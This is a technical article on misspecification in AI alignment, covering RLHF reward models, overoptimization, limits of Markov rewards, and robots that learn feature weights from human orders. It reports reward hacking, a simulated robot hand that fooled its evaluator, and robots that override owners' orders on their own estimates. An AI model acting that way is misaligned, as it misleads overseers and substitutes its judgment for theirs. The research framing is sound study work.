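# When a Model Class Leaves Out the Intended Behavior: Kinds of Misspecification in AI Alignment

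## What it means for a model class to leave out the intended behavior

In machine learning, a model class is the set of candidates a learning method chooses from. The candidates can be straight lines, neural networks of a given size, or possible descriptions of what a person wants. Methods for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, mostly work by selecting the candidate that best fits evidence from human judgments or behavior. When the right candidate is missing from the set, the method still returns an answer, which may fit the evidence fairly well. The amount of harm depends on what is missing and how the system uses the answer.

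### Rewards, policies and human comparisons

A reward is a number that scores an action or a response. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the next response. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to increase its expected reward. Someone has to supply that reward, and Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is hard to specify a reward formula for a household robot or a car in a busy city. Developers therefore often train a reward model, a learned function that scores actions or responses, and optimize the policy against its scores.

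The usual evidence for a reward model is a pile of comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take one from a public dataset: a user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is, one model answers "Jacob Zuma", another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change, and the user prefers the latter. To get from such choices to scores, most methods rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which is the assumption that a person prefers A to B with probability

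1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(A) − u(B)))),

where u is the person's utility and β says how consistently the person picks the better option. If A is better by one unit, a person with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time and a person with β = 3 picks it 95% of the time. Only differences in utility enter the formula, so adding ten points to every response to the same prompt changes nothing.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts these pieces together. Developers fit a reward model to human comparisons and then train the policy to score well on it. They usually add a KL penalty, a training term that keeps the policy close to a reference policy, typically the model as it was before this stage. The policy maximizes

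expected reward − λ × KL divergence from the reference,

where KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and a larger λ keeps the policy closer. The best policy under this objective has a simple form: each response gets its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. A response that the reference never produces therefore stays at zero. Any other response can come to dominate if its score is the highest and λ is small enough. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same formula in reverse and trains the policy on the comparisons directly, with the reward implied by the policy. That removes the separate reward model, though the Bradley-Terry assumption stays.

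### Misfit and three problems that resemble it

A learning problem is realizable if its true target is in the model class and misspecified if it is not. The misfit is the distance from the true target to the nearest member of the class. Theorists often assume that the misfit is zero. For example, *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) considers rewards that are linear in known features and assumes that the true reward is one of them. Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári (2023) remark in *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation* that the assumption rarely holds in practice and that the size of the violation is largely unknown.

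Misfit is easy to confuse with other reasons why a trained system falls short. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, separate three sources of error:

- Approximation error is the expected loss of the best member of the class minus the loss of the best possible predictor. This is misfit, measured in units of loss.
- Statistical error comes from judging candidates on a finite sample instead of the whole population.
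- Optimization error is the gap between the training loss that the algorithm reached and the lowest training loss available in the class.

The total excess loss is at most the approximation error, plus twice the statistical error, plus the optimization error. More data of the same kind reduces the statistical error and a better optimizer reduces the optimization error, but neither changes the approximation error.

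Poor optimization can do damage even when there is no misfit. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) trained a small language model against several reward models. One was perfectly accurate, meaning that it ranked every pair of outputs as the ground truth did, but its scores were close together. It produced a worse policy than some less accurate reward models. The correct ranking was available from the start, but training moved toward it slowly because the scores differed so little.

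Several candidates may also fit equally well. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes this problem from misspecification. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behavior, but two different rewards can make the same behavior optimal, so observing that behavior for longer cannot tell them apart. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) calls the set of rewards that remain plausible the feasible set, and proposes choosing whatever has the best worst-case performance across this set. That is sensible if the feasible set contains the true reward, but under misspecification it may not.

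In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues showed how large the ambiguity can be. They trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying only the random seeds. The 25 had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons; the largest ones reached 71.4% on a summarization task, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two reward models from different pretraining runs gave the top score to different responses, out of 16, more than half the time. Combining models into an ensemble reduced the problem but did not remove it, because all members shared some errors, such as scoring formulaic answers too highly. If a class leaves out the right answer, every member is wrong, and they may well all be wrong in the same direction, so agreement among candidates is at best weak evidence that the truth is one of them.

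### A straight line fitted to a curve

An example with one variable is enough to show the whole problem. Let x be a number from 0 to 1 that represents, for example, how much detail an answer contains. The true utility is −(x − 0.5)², which peaks at 0 when x = 0.5 and falls to −0.25 at both ends. The model class contains only straight lines. The data are unlimited, noiseless measurements of utility, spread uniformly over x from 0 to 0.6, with none above 0.6.

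The utility expands to −x² + x − 0.25. On an interval from 0 to a, the least-squares line through x² is ax − a²/6, or 0.6x − 0.06 when a = 0.6. Substituting this for x² gives the fitted reward, 0.4x − 0.19. It explains about 87% of the variance in the data (0.0048 out of 0.00552). A developer who tested it on fresh data from the same range would find 87% again and, by that check, judge it a good reward model.

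Maximizing this line picks x = 1, where the predicted utility is 0.21, higher than any option can achieve. The true utility there is −0.25, and no option is worse. Picking at random from the data would have given −0.07 on average, so optimizing a fairly accurate reward did worse than not optimizing at all. Maximizing the same line only within the data range picks x = 0.6, which has a true utility of −0.01, close to the best possible.

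More data between 0 and 0.6 would only make the estimate of the 0.4 slope more precise. Data from the whole range would flatten the fitted line and remove the falsely high prediction at x = 1, but the line would then predict the same value for every option and still not identify 0.5 as the best. A class that includes parabolas solves the problem. With noiseless data, a parabola fitted only to measurements between 0 and 0.3 recovers the peak, even though the peak lies outside that range. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) makes the general point that a correctly specified model fitted on one range of inputs carries over to another, while the best fit of a misspecified model can differ between ranges.

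A KL penalty changes the picture, though how much depends on the reference policy. If the reference never goes above 0.6, neither will the trained policy. Suppose instead that it spends 95% of its probability evenly between 0 and 0.6 and the other 5% evenly between 0.6 and 1. As λ falls, the predicted reward rises all the way, but the true utility does this:

| Penalty strength λ | Average true utility |
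|---|---|
| No training (reference policy) | −0.072 |
| 0.2 | −0.057 |
| 0.1 | −0.058 |
| 0.05 | −0.110 |
| 0.01 | −0.226 |

Language models trained with RLHF have shown the same rise and fall. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reproduces a well-known curve in which the score from the optimized reward model keeps rising, while the score from a separate "gold" reward model improves and then deteriorates. The paper calls the misspecification "decision-dependent" because optimization changes the responses, and so changes where the reward model has to extrapolate. Liu and colleagues likewise describe reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score without being correspondingly good, as decision-making under misspecification. They argue that the reward model's average error matters less than its error at the response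 that optimization selects. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) constructs a case with just two points in which RLHF lowers the true acceptance rate, although the reward looked predictive in training.

*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) proves a theorem that explains the example. It assumes that some member of the class is within ε of the truth at every input. Least squares may still choose a different member that is exactly right on most of the training range and badly wrong in a small part of it, because the two members have about the same average error. If inputs from that part occur up to R times as often in deployment as in training, the squared error in deployment can come arbitrarily close to R × ε², even with infinite data. With ε = 0.05 and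 R = 100, the typical error can grow from 0.05 to 0.5. In the straight-line example, R has no limit because x = 1 never occurs in training.

The same paper gives an algorithm that avoids this amplification by comparing two candidates only on inputs where their predictions differ substantially, so many tiny gains elsewhere can no longer offset one large error. The squared error then stays within a constant multiple of ε² for any finite R. This guarantee requires the condition on ε. If the best candidate is close to the truth only on average over the training data, no method that must return a member of the class can avoid the amplification.

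### Three grades of degradation

Skalse and Abate think that a model of human behavior entirely free of misspecification will never be realistic, except possibly in very narrow domains. That seems right, and it moves the question from whether a class is wrong to how much a slightly wrong class costs. Graceful degradation is a guarantee of the form

harm ≤ C × misfit + statistical error,

where harm is the shortfall from the intended result, the statistical error vanishes as data accumulate, and C is a modest constant. The name for C is the approximation factor. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, use an inequality of this shape for models that generate sequences.

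Suppose a learned reward is within ε of the true utility for every option. Then it overrates its top-ranked option by at most ε and underrates the truly best option by at most ε, so choosing its top-ranked option loses at most 2ε of true utility, and C is 2. But a small C is useful only when the misfit is also small. In the straight-line example, the line with the smallest worst-case error is flat at −0.125, which is off by 0.125 at the peak and at both ends. Twice that error is 0.25, the full difference between the best option and the worst, so the bound holds whichever option is chosen.

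**C is a small constant.** This is the case in ordinary prediction, where least squares attains a factor of 1 in the limit of infinite data if training and use share the same distribution. A slightly wrong class then performs only slightly worse than a correct one, so developers can reasonably treat misfit as one engineering error among others.

**In some settings, C grows**, often with the horizon H, the number of steps or tokens in one episode. Amortila and colleagues studied how well a learner can estimate long-run value when it discounts each further step by a factor γ and represents the world only by a fixed list of features. Even if the data cover every state, the best achievable factor for the worst-case error is 1/(2(1 − γ)), which is 5 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99. For next-token prediction, the standard way to train language models, the factor also grows with the length of the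 text. For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves a bound whose misfit term grows with the cube of the horizon, and warns that the penalty alone may fail when reward errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are not rare enough. In other settings, the factor grows with β. One example is distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that a method achieves.

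Harm can also grow with optimization pressure while the misfit stays the same, as the table of λ values shows. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, saw this in simulations. They wrote nine flawed rewards for traffic control, epidemic policy, blood glucose management and a video game, and trained agents of different capability on each. In five of the nine cases the true reward fell as agents became more capable, and in four it fell abruptly at some threshold of model size. One traffic reward replaced short commutes with high average speed. Small networks learned to merge cars onto a highway gently, but larger ones learned to park the merging cars on the ramp, which kept highway traffic fast and left the passengers stuck. These results come from small simulated agents and don't prove a bound on C, but they show that a flaw that looks harmless in a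 weak system can be harmful in a stronger one.

**No finite C exists.** Change the example so that utility equals x up to 0.6 and drops to −M above it. A straight line now fits the data perfectly, so the misfit measured on the data is zero, but maximizing the line loses more than M in utility, and M can be as large as one likes. Amortila and colleagues find the same thing in value estimation. When the data miss some states, for some problems no estimator has a finite factor. With full coverage and states that the learner can tell apart, the best factor in the same setting is exactly 1. How gracefully a model class degrades therefore depends not only on the class but also on the method, the data and how one measures misfit.

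It also matters where the errors fall. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) allows a linear model to be badly wrong about bad options, provided that its error at each option is at most a fraction ρ, below 1, of that option's shortfall from the best. Under this condition, a learner that fits straight lines and picks options repeatedly can still bring its average shortfall to zero. The curve in the example narrowly fails this condition, because a flat line at 0 has an error exactly equal to the shortfall everywhere, which makes ρ equal to 1, and tilting the line worsens the fit near the peak.

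### What can be missing

Researchers have sorted these failures in other ways. Pan and colleagues distinguish rewards that give the right considerations the wrong weights, rewards that use the wrong measure for a concept, and rewards that measure over too narrow a domain. *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and other Sequence Models* groups problems into model misspecification, ambiguous preferences and reward misgeneralization. Sorting by the missing element instead is useful because it suggests the repair. Several rows below draw on Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which has the broadest collection of examples.

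| What is missing | What the method assumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A reward able to express the task | Scores on single steps or answers add up to the goal | An even gender balance across many answers, which no score on one answer can require |
| A feature | The reward depends only on the listed features | An epidemic policy trained on health and economic costs, with political cost left out (Pan and colleagues) |
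| A correct account of human choice | People choose by a simple rule, such as noisy maximization | People discount the future hyperbolically, while most models assume exponential discounting (Skalse and Abate) |
| Information the evaluator lacks | The evaluator sees everything that matters | A robot hand that moved into the line of sight to an object, and to the evaluator seemed to grasp it (Casper and colleagues) |
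| Information the learner lacks | Ratings depend only on the reward model's inputs | A rater who judges answers for a purpose that nobody recorded |
| A way to combine people who disagree | One reward stands for everyone | Annotators and researchers who agree on 63% to 77% of comparisons (Casper and colleagues) |
| A policy the network can represent | The network can reproduce the intended behavior | An expert who uses the full history, copied by a model that sees only the present state (Rohatgi and colleagues) |

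One real system can have several of these problems at once, and fixing one does not fix the others. Casper and colleagues call standard reward modeling "doubly-misspecified" because a reward function represents even one person's values poorly and a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society. A chatbot trained on human comparisons may easily have two or three more problems: its raters overlook errors in long answers, they have different uses in mind, and the network is too small for the behavior they want.

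One gap can also look like another, which makes diagnosis harder than the table suggests. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer the longer of two answers and 40% always prefer the shorter. A Bradley-Terry model with a single reward can match the overall 60% exactly, but it then describes the raters as one person who mildly prefers longer answers and often errs. A developer who looked at the fit would conclude that the raters were careless, and might pay for more careful ones, when the problem was that the model couldn't represent two groups of raters.

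## Tasks that no reward on single steps can express

Most reinforcement learning methods use a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action. The agent maximizes the expected sum of these rewards, usually with each further step discounted by a factor γ. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that maximizing such a sum captures everything people mean by goals and purposes, a claim now known as the reward hypothesis. Very small counterexamples show that this does not hold for Markov rewards in every environment, so even a flexible class of them can leave out the true target.

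### Three definitions of a task

Testing the hypothesis requires a definition of "task" that does not already mention reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must write a reward that gets a learning agent, Bob, to do it. They let the task take three forms:

- A set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses the task if all acceptable policies are optimal and every other policy is strictly worse. A looser version lets the acceptable policies differ in value, as long as each of them beats every unacceptable one.
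- A partial ordering of policies, in which Alice might pick out some as great, some as good and some as bad, and the values have to agree with the ordering.
- A partial ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. An example is "reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least a subgoal in under twenty".

They prove that for each form there is some environment and some task that no Markov reward expresses. One such task is set on a grid, where Alice wants Bob to keep moving in the same direction and doesn't mind which. No Markov reward ranks the four policies that always move in one direction above all the others.

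If Alice wants exactly one deterministic policy, she can easily express this by giving +1 for the action that policy would take and −1 for any other, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*. But she must already know the right action in every state. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, add that training in a complex environment rarely reaches the optimal policy, so a reward should rank the imperfect policies correctly too. They therefore treat a task as a complete ordering of policies, which is much harder to express than a single desired policy.

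### The same action in two states

Suppose an assistant writes dates in letters and in invoices. It can put the day first (action a) or the month first (action b). Half the dates are in letters and half are in invoices, whatever the assistant does. The office accepts either format but wants the same one in both.

Write V(ab) for the average reward per date of a policy that uses a in letters and b in invoices, and similarly for the other three. With r(L, a) for the reward for using a in a letter and r(I, a) for using it in an invoice,

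V(aa) = ½ r(L, a) + ½ r(I, a)
V(bb) = ½ r(L, b) + ½ r(I, b)
V(ab) = ½ r(L, a) + ½ r(I, b)
V(ba) = ½ r(L, b) + ½ r(I, a)

The first two lines add up to the same four terms as the last two, so V(aa) + V(bb) = V(ab) + V(ba). But if both matching policies beat both mixed ones, the left side would be larger. So no choice of the four rewards can express what the office wants. Abel and colleagues use the reverse case, in which the agent should take different actions in the two states.

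Suppose raters compare whole policies and always prefer a matching one to a mixed one, and a developer fits a Bradley-Terry model with a Markov reward to their choices. Any such reward that scores aa above ab by some amount also scores bb below ba by the same amount. The best fit therefore gives all actions the same score and predicts 50% for every comparison, however much data there is, just as it would if the raters chose at random. If the developer then trains on this reward with a KL penalty, the policy stays where it started.

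The developer could instead reward day-first dates everywhere. That makes aa optimal, which satisfies the office, but it also ranks bb below both mixed policies. An assistant that starts out consistently month-first then has to become inconsistent on the way to the optimum, and may stay inconsistent if training stops early.

Abel and colleagues also give a procedure that finds a reward for a given environment whenever one exists. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows:

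1. Compute how often each acceptable policy visits each state, with later visits discounted. Do the same for the "fringe", the policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one action.
2. Write each policy's value as its visit frequencies times the unknown rewards. Require all acceptable policies to tie and every fringe policy to trail them by at least ε. These are linear conditions on the rewards.
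3. Use linear programming to find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is above zero, those rewards express the task. Otherwise no Markov reward does.

In the date example the fringe consists of the two mixed policies, and the equation above means that ε can't exceed zero. The procedure runs in polynomial time if rewards can take any real value.

They tried it on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and such sets became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. Nobody would want most of these random tasks, so the results are weak evidence about how often rewards fail to express real goals, but they do show that such failures aren't confined to contrived cases.

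### Several objectives, risk and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate look at three kinds of task that people plausibly want, and find that Markov rewards can express almost none of them.

A Markov reward cannot express some tasks with multiple objectives. Suppose an aid truck serves two villages, and the aim is to do as well as possible for whichever village gets less. If a share x of the trips goes to the first village, the quantity to maximize is the smaller of x and 1 − x, which peaks at one half. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can reproduce the ranking of a multi-objective task only if some weighted sum of the separate rewards produces the same ranking. Here any weighted sum is a straight line in x, so it is highest at one end, or flat if the weights are equal, and never ranks an even split above all others. Except in degenerate cases, such as a minimum that every policy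 already meets, the same theorem also rules out strict priorities (safety first, with speed only to break ties), counting how many targets a policy meets, and maximizing one reward subject to a minimum for another.

Their second class is risk-sensitive tasks. An agent might reasonably prefer a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually model this with a value that grows more slowly than the total, such as its square root. The certain 5 is then worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. But if the agent already has 100 points, the gamble is better, at 10.27 against 10.25. The right choice depends on the points so far, and a Markov reward can't take them into account unless the state records them. Skalse and Abate prove that if γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all trajectories in the same way, one reward's total is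 the other's multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant. Therefore, no Markov reward can turn a total into its square root or its logarithm. The theorem is about rankings of every conceivable trajectory, so a suitable reward can still exist in an environment shaped like a tree, where only one route leads to each state, though it would probably fail in other environments.

Skalse and Abate call the third class modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do. Their example is an instruction that the agent should always be able to return to its starting point, whether or not it does. If two buildings have identical rooms but a certain door locks behind the robot only in the first, going through that door is a mistake only in that building. They prove that in any single environment some ordinary reward ranks policies exactly as the modal task does, but that no single reward does so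 in all environments, unless the task doesn't really depend on the environment. A designer with a complete map could list the rooms to avoid, but much of the point of reinforcement learning is to handle places that nobody has mapped.

### Adding memory to the state

An obvious reply is that rewards on single steps are enough if the state includes the right information, and this is true in the date example. If the state also records the format of the first date the assistant wrote, the designer can give a reward of 1 for every later date that matches it. After the first date, both matching policies then earn 1 per date, and both mixed policies earn ½ on average. The record has three possible values (nothing yet, day first, month first), so the number of states grows from two to six.

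The same trick works much more generally. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) start with a utility for each complete history and reward each step with the change in utility it brings. These changes add up to the utility of the whole history, so an agent that maximizes total reward also maximizes that utility. Chatbots already have some of this benefit because their state is the conversation so far, and a score for the whole conversation can penalize an inconsistency anywhere in it.

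The number of possible histories grows quickly with their length. With four states and three actions, there are 12 possible state-action pairs at each step and about 62 billion histories of ten steps. A learner that treats each history as a new state will almost never see the same one twice. Bowling and colleagues concede that a bounded agent may be unable to compute a reward that depends on the entire history.

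One way to reduce how much history must be tracked is to use a reward machine, a finite set of memory states with rules for moving between them as events occur. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) studies learning with such machines because, in general, dependence on an unlimited history prevents efficient learning. The smallest possible memory depends on the person's preferences, and Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, identifies it exactly for a broad class of them. Two histories can share a memory state if they end in the same physical state, if the person is indifferent between them under every common plan for the future, and if both conditions still hold after any common next step. Merging all such histories leaves the smallest memory that still lets the person evaluate plans step by step.

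Even a plain sum of objectives may need some memory if the objectives have different discount factors, as *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out. If one objective has γ = 0.9 and another has γ = 0.5, their weights after five steps are 0.59 and 0.03, so a trade-off that began as even is now about 19 to 1. To stick to the original plan, an agent has to know how much time has passed.

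How far does memory repair the three classes of task?

Adding the running total to the state fully handles square-root risk aversion, because the designer can then reward each rise in the total's square root. A penalty on variance is harder to express. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1 itself. If the penalty is large enough, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the first result, and adding that result to the state allows a reward that makes this policy optimal. But even a reward that depends on the full history can't reproduce every ranking that a variance penalty implies. Suppose the goal is the average minus half the variance. A certain 0 scores 0, a certain 10 scores 10, and a coin flip between them scores 5 − 12.5 = −7.5. Under any such reward, the coin flip's expected value is the average of the values of the two certain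 outcomes, so it can't rank below both.

**Multiple objectives.** For a similar reason, adding memory to the reward doesn't help when the goal concerns averages across runs. Suppose the aid truck makes a single trip and the driver decides by coin flip. Each village then gets half a delivery on average, which is better under the original goal than sending the truck to either village for certain. No reward on histories can rank the coin flip above both certain options. If instead the truck makes many trips and the aim is an even split within each month, the reward only needs a count of past deliveries. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general point by showing that no function of whole trajectories can express the goal of making some trajectory happen with at least a given probability,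 with no extra credit for exceeding it. An even gender balance across a chatbot's conversations is the same kind of goal, since each conversation is a separate run.

**Modal tasks.** A robot cannot tell from even a perfect record of the past whether the next door locks behind it. It needs a model of the environment, because if it learned only from experience, it might have to get locked in to find out. Skalse and Abate propose rewards that take the environment's dynamics as an extra input, and note that some existing methods for avoiding side effects already solve tasks of this sort.

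### The case for the reward hypothesis

Defenders of the hypothesis can accept all of these theorems and still deny that the counterexamples are proper goals. Bowling and colleagues make the most careful version of this argument. They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, and prove that a Markov reward represents it if and only if the preference meets five conditions. (They let the discount vary from step to step.) The first four are the classical axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

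- Completeness: the person can compare any two options, even if only to call them equal.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles, as a group's majority votes can.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The fifth requirement, which is their own, is that adding the same step before two possible futures multiplies the difference between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

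Bowling and colleagues can therefore explain each counterexample. A preference for matching or opposite actions violates the fifth condition because the value of one choice depends on another. Adding more information to the state fixes this. In Abel and colleagues' second example, Alice cares what Bob would do in a state he never reaches. Bowling and colleagues set this example aside because they think two policies that produce the same histories should count as equally good. Constraints on averages violate independence. For example, a productive option that narrowly fails a safety requirement ranks below a less productive one that meets it. If each is mixed with the same very safe option, they may both pass, and the productive one then ranks higher. Bowling and colleagues also think irrational human behavior doesn't refute the hypothesis, since a person can have coherent goals and pursue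 them badly.

How convincing this defense is depends on whether one finds its five conditions compelling. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, think designers should ask whether the conditions are compelling each time they write a reward, because completeness excludes values that people may be unable to compare, such as happiness and justice, and independence excludes some attitudes to risk. Abel also co-wrote the defense, so the two positions are closer than they may look. Subramani and colleagues leave open whether objectives that violate the conditions are reasonable.

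Some preferences that violate independence seem reasonable. A regulator who caps a factory's average emissions has such a preference, and few people would call the cap irrational. A defender of independence can answer that the cap stands in for some underlying harm that adds up across outcomes. That is plausible for emissions, but less so for the coin flip between two villages, where the fairness lies in the equal chance rather than in either outcome.

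The dispute matters less for alignment than it might seem, because both sides agree that a Markov reward fails if the state omits something the goal depends on. Skalse and Abate observe that most reward-learning algorithms fit a Markov reward to whatever state they are given. Someone therefore still has to check that the state includes everything the goal depends on.

### Learning what to remember

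A designer who doesn't know which past events matter could try to learn that too. In *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, Hyde and Santos (2024) learn a reward machine directly from data and use it to convert a history-dependent reward into an equivalent Markov one. Earlier methods generally needed a person to list the relevant events.

Two papers from 2026 address harder versions of the problem. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* tries to recover a reward machine from an agent's behavior without access to the rewards, memory states or event labels. As with ordinary rewards, several machines can make the same policy optimal, and the paper defines the minimal machine as the one among these with the fewest memory states. Adding memory can remove the misfit, but it also leaves more candidates that the evidence cannot distinguish. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian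 Reinforcement Learning* addresses the next stage, training a policy when both the reward and the next observation depend on the entire history. Its benchmark is the best policy that can use all of that history. Haskell's theory takes the person's preferences as given, so it identifies the memory those preferences require but does not show how to learn them from a limited number of noisy human judgments.

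### Several rewards instead of one

Another repair is to keep the rewards Markov but use more than one. The date example needs two. The first gives +1 for a day-first date in a letter and −1 for a day-first date in an invoice, and the second gives the reverse. A policy is acceptable if neither average is below zero. The matching policies average zero on both rewards, while each mixed policy averages −½ on one of them and fails. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that this works for every set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. The restriction to deterministic policies matters because an assistant that flips a coin for every date also averages zero on both rewards, so it passes even though its date formats are inconsistent.

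Rewards in this style can also express the truck's goal if the designer maximizes the smaller of the two averages. But Subramani and colleagues show that the fully general version requires a separate reward for each combination of state, action and next state, or 100,000 rewards for an environment with 100 states and ten actions. They compared 17 ways to state an objective and concluded that none was both broadly expressive and easy to optimize. Five of them, including reward machines, can each express something that the other four cannot. Algorithms do exist for particular goals, such as strict priorities and constraints, and Skalse and Abate suggest that ordinary gradient methods should work whenever the rule that combines the objectives is smooth.

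### The loss from the nearest Markov reward

Developers will often use a single Markov reward anyway, so it matters how much they lose by doing so. The 2ε bound for choosing among options also holds for policies, with ε as the largest error in any policy's value, but we lack a useful bound on ε for the tasks above. Skalse and Abate list the worst-case loss from representing several objectives with one reward as an open problem, and no general bound seems to have appeared since.

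The small examples suggest that any such bound would need strong conditions. If the matching date policies score 1 and the mixed ones 0, the nearest Markov reward, judged by its largest error on any policy, values all four at ½. That largest error is ½, but every policy ties for best, and picking a mixed one loses a full point, the largest possible loss. The nearest reward for the truck is also flat, and raising it even slightly for one village sends every trip there.

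A reward for day-first dates everywhere can assign 1 to aa, ½ to the mixed policies and 0 to bb. Its misfit is 1, twice that of the nearest reward, yet optimizing it fully loses nothing. The nearest reward is therefore not always the safest one to optimize. A designer who can add neither memory nor further rewards may do better by rewarding one acceptable behavior than by fitting the whole preference as closely as possible.

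## A robot that lacks a feature people care about

Robots often learn a reward as a weighted sum of features, such as speed or distance from a person. A designer lists the features, and the robot learns the weights from human behavior. If the list omits something people care about, no choice of weights can represent what they want. The robot will still find the best-fitting weights and may treat sensible instructions as mistakes.

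### Orders that the robot may refuse

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem with a repeated game. In each round, a robot faces a new set of actions, each described by its features. A person who knows the true weight of each feature orders one of the actions. The robot doesn't know the weights, but it has seen every order so far, and it can carry out the new one or do something else. The person is Boltzmann-rational, meaning she orders each action with probability proportional to exp(β × its value), so she usually orders a good action but sometimes makes a mistake.

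The robot estimates the weights from the orders and takes whichever action scores best under its estimate. Two quantities describe how this turns out:

- Obedience is the probability that the robot follows the order.
- The autonomy advantage is the expected reward of the robot's action minus the expected reward of the ordered action.

A robot that always obeys has an obedience of 1 and an advantage of 0, since following an order earns exactly what the order is worth. A robot can do better only by disobeying. Milli and colleagues prove that if the robot's model is correct, acting on the average of its beliefs about the weights never gives a negative advantage, and gives a positive one if the person ever errs. The more often people err, the more the robot eventually gains by overriding them, but the more slowly it learns, because their orders are worse evidence.

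The simulations used 10 actions per round and 10 features, and drew every weight and feature value from a standard normal distribution. The noise parameter was 2 in the paper's notation, which corresponds to β = 0.5 here. The robot used the maximum likelihood estimate, the weights that make the observed orders most probable. Milli and colleagues then gave the robot too many features or too few.

With surplus features, the robot was more obedient than with the correct list, and its advantage still rose to the maximum. A robot that lacked features was less obedient than it should have been, and its advantage could be negative, in which case its owner would have been better off with a robot that always followed orders.

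When a robot lacks a feature people care about, its model class doesn't contain the true weights. Adding irrelevant features does little lasting harm because the true weights are still in the class, with zeros for those features. It also gives the robot more ways to explain an order, which probably accounts for the extra obedience.

### Orders that no weights can explain

A simple lemma explains the disobedience. A robot that maximizes an estimated reward will follow an order only if some weights in its class make that order optimal. Milli and colleagues give an example with three actions whose features are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). For any weights, one of the outer two actions scores at least as well as the middle one, so the robot has no reason to choose the middle one even if the person keeps ordering it.

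A missing feature can leave a sensible order outside the model class. Suppose a robot can carry coffee across a room by three routes, and its owner values speed but loses 5 points if the cup passes over her laptop.

| Route | Speed | Over the laptop? | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 3 | Yes | −2 |
| Medium | 2 | No | 2 |
| Slow | 1 | No | 1 |

With β = 1, she orders the medium route 72% of the time, the slow one 27% and the fast one 1%. A robot whose model includes both speed and the laptop will eventually learn her weights and take the medium route every time. It then earns 2 per trip, compared with an average of 1.68 for a robot that always obeys her orders.

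If the laptop is removed from the robot's features, no weight on speed makes the medium route best. A positive weight favors the fast route, and a negative weight favors the slow one. The ordered routes have an average speed of 1.75, which is below the midpoint of 2, so the best-fitting weight is slightly negative. After enough orders, the robot takes the slow route every time, and further orders only increase its confidence that she prefers slow deliveries. It then follows only 27% of her orders and earns 1 per trip, for an autonomy advantage of −0.68 instead of +0.32.

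### Obeying first and checking the fit

Milli and colleagues turn the lemma into a test for missing features. The robot does the following:

1. It obeys every order for the first ten rounds.
2. For each of these orders, it estimates the weights from that order alone, and checks whether the ordered action is the best one under that estimate.
3. It counts how often the two agree.
4. If the share that agree is below 1 − ε, for some small ε chosen in advance, it goes on obeying indefinitely. Otherwise it starts acting on its estimate from all the orders.

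In the simulations, this robot had a higher advantage than the original one when features were missing, and did just as well when none were. The speed-only coffee robot would agree with about three orders in ten and stay obedient. If it had both features, it would agree with all ten and then earn the full advantage.

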